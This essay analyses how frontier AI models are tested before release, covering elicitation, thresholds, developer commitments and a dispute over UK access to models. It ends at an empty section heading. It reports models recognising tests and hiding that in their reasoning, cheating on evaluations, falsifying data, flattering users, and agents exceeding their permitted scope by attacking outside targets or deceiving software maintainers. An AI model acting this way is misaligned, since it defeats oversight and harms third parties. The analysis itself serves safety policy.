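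The attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to prefer the wider definition, because a check just before a public launch would have come too late to prevent it. In favor of the narrower one, a developer can monitor and cut off its staff's use of a model far more easily than that of millions of customers, and staff often find problems by working with the model. Developers mostly avoid choosing between the two in their written policies. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies, found that testing typically took place during training, before deployment and afterwards.

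Release to selected partners is also disputed. California counts it as deployment. The American executive order puts the government's 30 days before the partners' access, but nobody has published criteria for choosing partners. In her article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu wants the standards agency NIST to publish some. The criteria would affect how much testing is enough, because a release to five vetted banks carries much less risk than one to several hundred companies, though both could be described as release to selected partners.

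### Which version, and with which safeguards

Developers usually give outside testers a near-final version of the product, and readers have to trust that any later changes were small.

The question of what testing is adequate comes up again after a model's release. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots" to the system card for Astra, the model it had released at the start of the month. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works unattended for days can go wrong in ways that a chatbot cannot, even if the underlying model is the same. Retesting everything for each product would be wasteful, but developers decide for themselves which products differ enough to need new tests.

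Testers mostly agree that they should measure dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. One of OpenAI's biology tests, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, shows why. OpenAI treats 80%, the experts' score, as a warning level. The model Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, and OpenAI relied on this higher figure as a cautious upper limit. For the most dangerous biology questions, it also tested a "helpful-only" version, which is trained not to refuse.

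The disagreement is mostly over how far such results apply to the released product. OpenAI says its tests of whether models attack planted targets show how they behave without cyber safeguards, "not normal production use". That is a fair caution about misuse by ordinary customers, but it is less reassuring about a stolen model or the company's own research, where staff may run models with fewer safeguards than the public gets.

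### How long testers get and how hard they try

A model's score depends on how well testers draw out its abilities, a process evaluators call elicitation. Testers can give the model better tools, more attempts, or more tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. According to METR, even under the early frameworks, the aim was to elicit a model's full capabilities. But nobody can show that a test has done so, because testers might always have found more by allowing more tokens.

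Tests by the UK institute, AISI, show how much the token budget matters. In February 2026, AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens to estimate how fast models' cyber abilities were growing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April, it allowed Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and reported that the model was still improving as it approached that limit.

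On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the test, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Two OpenAI models did so the first time the institute used it. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

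GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Under February's limit, the institute would have stopped that run after about 3% of those tokens and could easily have concluded that the model was incapable of the attack.

The institute said its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better tools, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve the result. But the test conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one Windows security feature was off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre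 said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization. The result is therefore a floor for what the two models can do in that network with the safeguards off, but not for what a customer could do to a real company with the public version.

Time limits testing more than money does in practice. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a team with a week could complete only a few such runs in sequence, though it could run several at once. Building a test from scratch takes months, and the team has to start before it has seen the model. When time is short, testers mostly use the tests they already have, which have been getting too easy for new models. By the spring of 2026, the newest models were scoring close to 100% on some of the UK institute's cyber tests.

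Developers have an interest in short testing windows, since they lose sales and their models age while they wait. One possible solution is for developers to give testers earlier checkpoints, so that they can build and adjust their tests during training. Testers would then need only a short final check, but developers would have to let outsiders see their unfinished work.

### Who tests, and which result stops a release

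A developer's own staff know the model best and can run any version of it, but they work for the company that wants to launch it. Outsiders are more independent but depend on the developer for access. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It found that the frameworks tend to mention outside experts but differ on when to involve them and how much they do. Some describe asking experts for feedback, while others mention full third-party evaluations.

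They also found that frameworks often do not explain the choice of threshold or how a test score translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. They recommend that a company specify in advance which results can lead it to go ahead, strengthen the safeguards, withhold the release or stop development.

OpenAI's biology tests for Astra show why thresholds are hard to justify. To judge whether the model had reached the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of skills such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function. It wrote that thresholds were difficult to set for three of the tests, and it drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four thresholds, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical in biology. For the lower level, High, Astra exceeded three of the four warning thresholds, but OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have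 become too easy to be informative. It kept the High safeguards as a precaution. None of these scores could have blocked the release by itself, and a different group of experts might have set different thresholds.

What developers publish affects how well outsiders can check such judgments. OpenAI's card gives scores, thresholds and some of the flaws in its tests, but omits the names of the products that Astra broke into, because their makers may not have fixed the vulnerabilities yet. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders must rely on OpenAI's claim that the targets were well protected. The EU code requires a company to publish only a summary of the report it sends to the AI Office, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Some developers publish their cards late or not at all.

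### Models that recognize a test or cheat on it

Even a long and well-funded test can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. Testers look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception, the model expressed awareness that it was in a test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 28% at the first setting.

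OpenAI tried to get around the problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. The gap in flags was about the same size when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had shown awareness, which suggests that awareness did not explain Astra's better conduct.

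However, this check detects test awareness only when it appears in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is shorter than its predecessor's and contains less incriminating information, and that Astra is much better at controlling what its reasoning contains. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model hasn't recognized a test. Hiding the signs of a test is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sealed environment had identified the institute by name despite AISI's countermeasures.

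Cheating distorts scores differently because it can make a model look more capable than it is. The UK institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, some training versions of Astra worked out how many correct answers to expect because a label in the test environment included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

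METR ran into the same difficulty in June 2026, when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it can complete about half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Neither figure is clearly right, because a model that cheats may have been unable to do the task legitimately or may have found the shortcut before trying to do it properly. If a rule required extra safeguards above, say, 100 hours, its application to GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore depend on a scoring decision that few lawmakers would think to specify.

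### Keeping the tests contained

To find out the worst a model could do, testers have to remove its safeguards and give it realistic tools, which makes the test itself dangerous. Three sets of incidents came to light in July 2026. In one, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. In another, which Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month, its models breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, with some breaches dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

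On 28 July, the UK institute found the third in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

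The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It wanted them to be able to do what a capable human attacker could. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, and says both choices were common practice. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task appear impossible within its limits. Staff noticed the activity only afterwards, through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring of the evaluation as it ran. The institute admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

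The institute now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is adding live monitoring and checks that the agents can solve each task as intended. The Zero Energy runs later in the year had no internet access. An agent that cannot look up documentation or download tools may do worse than a real attacker would. But giving it internet access puts people at risk who never agreed to take part in a test, and the institute says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. A test that cannot contain the agent is inadequate, even if its results are accurate.

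### GPT-6 Astra against three standards

OpenAI appears, from its published account, to have followed its own framework, and its outside testers' results give some reason to think that it did not understate the danger. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in the company's main suite and none of the hardest, "Elite" ones. According to OpenAI's card, Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

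OpenAI could have used that result as an excuse not to declare its model Critical, but it relied instead on its own experts' tests, which gave the model up to 64 helper agents and web access. Without the experts' help, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 more to break into the official release. The weaker part of OpenAI's case is its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because the framework leaves that judgment to the company.

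Four outside groups tested Astra for particular dangers, and OpenAI's card summarizes their findings:

| Tester | What it tested | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SecureBio | Biology | Highest score it had recorded on a virology test, 57.8% |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
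| UK institute | Attacks outside the permitted scope | Attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs |

The UK institute's result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's test, in which Astra attacked none of the planted targets. The institute's simulation was modeled on recent real incidents, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In it, Astra attacked outsiders, though it did so in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

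Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, so the institute could not tell how the model would act in a real one. The institute still did not dismiss the result, because other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. The institute has no pass mark, and OpenAI released the model with the finding in its card. This is roughly what voluntary testing can achieve. Customers learned on launch day about something OpenAI's own test had missed, but nobody outside the company had a say in what to do about it.

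The EU's Code of Practice calls for more than either. A company must try to bring out a model's full abilities, guard against the model hiding them, and give its evaluators adequate time, information and access. Astra's testers covered hacking, biology and loss of control, and some of them worked with versions that had fewer safeguards. It is less clear that they had enough time. Apollo had the model for three days, and only two of those included fast access to a version with visible reasoning. It concluded that its low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the testing period was short and the model was aware of tests. That makes Apollo's time hard to call adequate, although compliance with the code would presumably depend on the whole set of evaluations.

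The code also requires developers to cover manipulation. OpenAI may have done so in its report to the AI Office, but these reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company fully met the code.

### Proposals for a common standard

The US institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024, revised January 2025), advises developers to work out how someone might misuse a model, decide how much risk is acceptable, measure and reduce the risk before release, and watch for misuse afterwards. The guidance is voluntary and lets developers set the acceptable level of risk, the question on which companies differ most. It also addresses misuse by people, whereas no one had instructed the agents in the July incidents to attack outsiders.

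Governments could instead build the tests themselves. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, is the first benchmark from the US institute's partnership with Scale AI, which began in February 2025. The government chose the subject. The answers have both harmless and harmful uses, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the example of how to synthesize a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, and Scale found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

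Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them, and Max Fenkell, its head of policy, says governments need their own tests for this reason. But secrecy also prevents other chemists from checking whether the questions are good. It may not last, since a developer that runs the model on its own servers could in principle see every question testers send. A correct answer about chemistry also does not show that a novice could carry out the procedure in a laboratory. Scale has a commercial interest as well, since it sells evaluations, and Fenkell told FedScoop that it could easily build more such tests in any field the government cares about.

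A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, backed by evidence of which test results are only a part. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The UK institute has published templates for AI safety cases since 2024, and OpenAI made a proposal on them in September 2026. A safety case is harder to satisfy mechanically than a list of required tests, because a reader can ask at each step whether the evidence supports the claim.

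But the easiest argument no longer works for the most capable models. One of the UK institute's templates helps a developer show that a model cannot carry out serious cyber attacks. For Astra, the developer would instead have to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not choose to attack, and the second claim rests on the kind of test that models increasingly recognize. The developer also writes the safety case itself, usually when it already wants to launch. This has gone wrong in other industries. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

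Ziosi and colleagues propose combining the companies' frameworks with established international standards, which require an organization to justify its risk criteria and check that its controls work. They acknowledge that these standards are abstract and were not designed for frontier AI. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, while the UK institute's hardest cyber test was useful only once. A workable standard would probably have to specify what changes slowly, such as how much time and access testers get and who sees the results, and leave the tests themselves to a body that can replace them every few months.

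## Do developers test as they promised?

There is no agreed standard for adequate testing, so the simplest way to judge developers is by their own promises. As far as outsiders can tell, the leading developers have mostly kept their promise to test, though they have sometimes rushed the tests or reported the results late. Other companies made similar promises but have published no evidence that they test for dangerous abilities. It is harder to establish what the tests change, because developers seldom hold a model back and say little when they do.

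### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. On red-teaming, for example, they asked whether a company used its own staff, whether it used outsiders, and whether the tests covered every risk the commitments list. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

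The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worse on testing than on most other subjects. They averaged 35% on the three red-teaming indicators, and six companies (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce) met none of the three.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
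|---|---|
| Red-teams with its own staff | 7 |
| Red-teams with outsiders | 8 |
| Covers all the listed risks in red-teaming | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Reports safety evaluations | 5 |
| Reports results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to meet the indicators on covering all the risks and on sharing information with government. They met the information-sharing indicator through their 2024 agreements with the US institute. Google and Microsoft have since signed agreements too, so four of the 16 companies would probably meet it now.

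The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the forum's six members are the July signatories without Inflection. Inflection, most of whose staff left for Microsoft in March 2024, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Signing early therefore seems to have mattered less than being a large company at the frontier. Forum membership also raised scores directly. Amazon met two information-sharing indicators, together worth almost 7 percentage points, just by belonging.

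The study's abstract gives an average score of 17% for protecting model weights, but the body gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the score tables but appears in the text among eleven companies with zero. Palantir may have received the marks automatically because it largely doesn't build models. The overall average is about 53% with or without those marks, not the 54% given in the abstract of the shorter version that Wang and colleagues published at a conference. These discrepancies don't affect the scores on testing.

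### What a score based on disclosure can show

A company met an indicator if its published documents showed that it had done what it promised. It failed if the researchers found no such documents, so a company that tested carefully but published nothing got the same score as one that never tested. Incomplete evidence earned no partial credit. Adobe said it red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but failed the indicator on internal red-teaming because it did not make clear which risks it had covered. Amazon described several rounds of red-teaming but failed the indicator on coverage because nothing showed that it had tested for self-copying or the effects of tool use.

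The scoring could also be generous. Companies that make no audio or images automatically met all four indicators on labeling AI-generated content, which gave Anthropic four of its 24 points. Wang and colleagues also credited a company for a constructive step even if it acted against that step elsewhere. A high score does not show that the tests were difficult or that the company waited for the results before launch.

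Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Describing exactly how they guard their model weights would help thieves, and they may not be free to publish what they tell governments. But those reasons do not explain why only five of the 16 companies reported safety evaluations, while all 16 reported what their models could do, information that also helps sell the models.

Companies sometimes judged themselves more favorably than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They recommend that signatories of future commitments report after, say, six months on what they have done, especially what they changed because of the promise.

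Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, came to a similar view after the first year, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it did not test for this but did assess autonomous hacking, which could be considered a precursor. Hacking would help a model copy itself onto other machines, but a hacking test does not measure whether the model can copy itself.

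### The record by mid-2026

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI. Its overall grades cover much besides testing, such as military contracts and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The grade for risk assessment is more useful here because it concerns the tests that companies ran on their flagship models.

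The institute's grading sheets also record which dangers each company reported testing for. The five in the table are chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, automated AI research, scheming or deception by the model, and manipulation of people.

| Company and model | Risk assessment | Overall | Dangers with no reported test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | C+ | None |
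| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | C | Manipulation |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | C | None |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | D+ | Manipulation |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D- | F | Automated AI research |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | F | D- | All five |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | F | D- | All five |
| DeepSeek, V4 | F | F | All five |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | F | F | All five |

Of the four companies at the bottom, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) signed the Seoul commitments, which include assessing the risks of frontier models before deployment. Alibaba and DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry commitments, which include red-teaming. According to the institute, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that it had tested last, but it has published no details of those tests.

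Their silence is weaker evidence than an American company's would be. The institute notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks, and that Chinese companies tend to follow government standards, even drafts, whereas American companies make public promises. Mistral signed Europe's code, under which a company reports its assessments to the AI Office rather than to the public. Any of the four may have run tests that outsiders have not seen, but promises that outsiders cannot check give them little assurance.

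The leaders test a lot but earned only a C+, and the reviewers objected mainly to what was missing. No company reported a controlled trial measuring how much its listed model helps people do something dangerous, compared with people working without it. Anthropic had run such trials on Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which trained biologists tried to work out how to reconstruct a virus, but not on Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned one since the GPT-5 system card. These trials are too slow to repeat for every release, but the quicker tests that replace them give weaker evidence of what a real person could do.

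The reviewers also found that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. Paid testers are not necessarily dishonest, but the company can hire someone else next time.

Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing of its model related to use by its own staff, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This did not break the White House commitments, because their testing regime covers public releases.

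The grades depend on what companies choose to disclose, as the earlier scores did. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and xAI failed to answer for the first time. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful. Differences of one grade between companies mean little, especially because each reviewer could decide how to weight the indicators.

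### Late reports and shortened tests

The first well-known complaint about rushed testing concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to Transformer, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its internal safety tests into one week. A whistleblower told the *Post* that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

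In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

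Automation is a fair answer for tests made up of questions with known answers, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight. It is a poorer answer when testers have to learn how a new model behaves and find ways to draw out its abilities, as Apollo Research had to in its three days with GPT-6 Astra more than a year later.

Companies also published the documents late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined the model.

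OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said none was coming because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The White House commitments partly support this, since the September version covers only models more powerful overall than the company's existing best, and OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than the widely used GPT-4o, which had a card. A developer that decides which of its releases are important enough to document can exempt many of them.

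xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any report on safety testing. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly, and one at Anthropic called the omission reckless and a break with the practice of other major developers. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card about six weeks after the launch, so customers had been using the model all that time without seeing the results.

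None of these replies rejected the duty. Google and OpenAI argued that a particular release fell outside it, and xAI's adviser said the company had done the testing even though it had not published the report. Such excuses are some evidence of a norm. A late card breaks a promise to report but does not show that the company skipped the tests, though critics often conflate the two failures.

### Do results change decisions?

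A worrying result usually leads a developer to add safeguards and release the model. Before launching Muse Spark in April 2026, Meta concluded that without safeguards the model met its framework's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. It added protections and judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower". Anthropic could not be sure whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the company's threshold for helping to make known weapons, so it applied protections at least as strong as those it requires above that threshold. It had also experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's hacking ability. In both cases testing appears to have affected what customers got.

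Other results had no visible effect on releases. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and more manipulative than its predecessor, and the company released it anyway. xAI had set no formal threshold for either trait, so the release didn't break its own rules. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models but saw no evidence of severe problems, and Apollo Research found no substantially higher risk of catastrophe from scheming. Releasing GPT-5.5 was probably reasonable on that evidence, but neither company had said beforehand how much worse a model would have to be for it to stop a release.

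OpenAI has admitted to one wrong decision of this kind. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and it withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behavior block future launches even when the measurements look good.

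The clearest case of a test result stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the model's planned October launch after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Earlier that month, it had released GPT-6 Astra even though the UK institute had found that the model sometimes attacked outside targets in simulation. In both cases, tests found that the model went beyond what it was permitted to do. GPT-6.1 may have been considerably worse, or OpenAI may have become more cautious, but outsiders cannot tell because the company has published no threshold for this behavior.

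Meta's example is less clear. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Those concerns could have come from a bad test result, unfinished safeguards or a fear of theft. Zuckerberg also had a reason to mention the delay, because it supported his suggestion that the industry did not need to slow down together.

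Meanwhile, developers have loosened their promises about what they will do if a test result is bad. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That is true of the pledges to pause, but less true of testing itself. Although Meta loosened its promises, for instance, it ran more internal and outside evaluations than before and rose from sixth place to fourth in the index.

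The public record probably misses some decisions that tests did change. A developer that gets a bad result can retrain the model and test it again before anyone outside knows it exists. California's law requires a developer to publish a summary of its assessments when it deploys a model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it never deploys.

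## What happened when Washington asked labs to hold models back from British testers?

Developers choose whether to test a model and who tests it. In September 2026, the White House reportedly tried to influence that choice by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them. Less than three weeks later, the press reported that the administration had changed its mind.

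Before the summer, British ministers had spoken of early access as settled. On 20 May one of them told Parliament that the institute was one of the only labs in the world that had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to the proceedings on Westminster Brief.

### The June ban on foreign users

Bloomberg's report on the September request added that the US government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. This is broadly right. It refers to the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were temporary and came after Anthropic had launched Fable. The controls covered even foreigners working for American AI companies, and Anthropic took the models off the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к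 новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of *Financial Times* reporting.

The ban came too late to stop British tests before the launch. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ban's effect on later testing is less clear. The institute's British staff are foreign nationals under American law, so on its face the ban applied to them. They had run Mythos 5 by late July, when the institute found that the model's agents had acted outside one of its exercises, but those runs may have taken place before the ban began or after it ended.

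Although the June controls were about a jailbreak rather than testing, they showed that the US government could cut off a foreign tester without mentioning it. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the British Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

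### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, the first model it gave only to vetted American organizations, leaving out the UK institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, so the institute could presumably have tested that model as an ordinary customer, but only with its safeguards on.

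It was unclear who had decided to hold Mythos 5.1 back from British testers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. Anthropic said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. According to a government source quoted by the *Financial Times*, some British officials suspected that the Trump administration had asked for the model to stay in America, but nobody had confirmed this.

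Anthropic had good reason to avoid another conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a threat to the American supply chain after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was suing over the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. OpenAI, which launched GPT-6 Astra in the same week as Mythos 5.1, did let the UK institute test its model before release.

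Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade. Byrne was already annoyed that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet his committee, and had complained about the delay on 7 September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

De Zoete said that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including Astra, and could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). This was a smaller claim than the minister had made in May. Testing a range of models lets the institute follow how fast AI is advancing,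 but it cannot warn developers about flaws in models it cannot access.

Ministers said even less. On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the withheld model. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

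### The request to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House. Politico cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

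Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the companies declined to comment and the White House did not reply. Officials from both governments had now described the same request, so it was very likely made, but none of them was named. The press accounts give no date for it. Politico took the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying, which can be right only if the White House had asked before 1 September.

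The senior official gave Politico two reasons: the companies were American, and reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government would want to repair its own networks before foreigners could use it. The UK institute's trouble containing agents in July was another reason for caution.

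But the argument doesn't explain why the UK institute in particular had to wait. American developers had lost control of their agents too, with worse results. According to Kelly, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Once anyone can use a model, withholding it from a government tester protects very little, except perhaps the version without safeguards.

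It is also doubtful that this was always the policy. Bloomberg described the request as a change, and only weeks earlier the UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI had submitted Astra to both governments, so both accounts could be true if American officials finished testing it before the British started. Outsiders cannot check because the administration has not published any such policy.

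The White House was formally asking only to test models first, but that may leave the British no time to test them before launch. The American framework allows the government up to 30 days with a model, and developers often release new models only weeks apart. If a company finishes a model on 1 October and American officials take the full 30 days, giving the British two weeks would delay the release until mid-November. A company in a close race would be tempted to launch and let the British test the public version.

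The reports do not mention any legal penalty for refusing. But according to Politico, as relayed by the Greek news site Enikos in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the companies had to choose between disappointing the UK institute and angering the White House. After June, Anthropic knew how much angering the White House could hurt it.

The report came at an awkward time for Burnham. He had met President Trump in New York two days before and used the trip to argue that the UK institute should play a leading role in AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the effect of the request and insisted the two governments were working closely together.

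### The reported reversal

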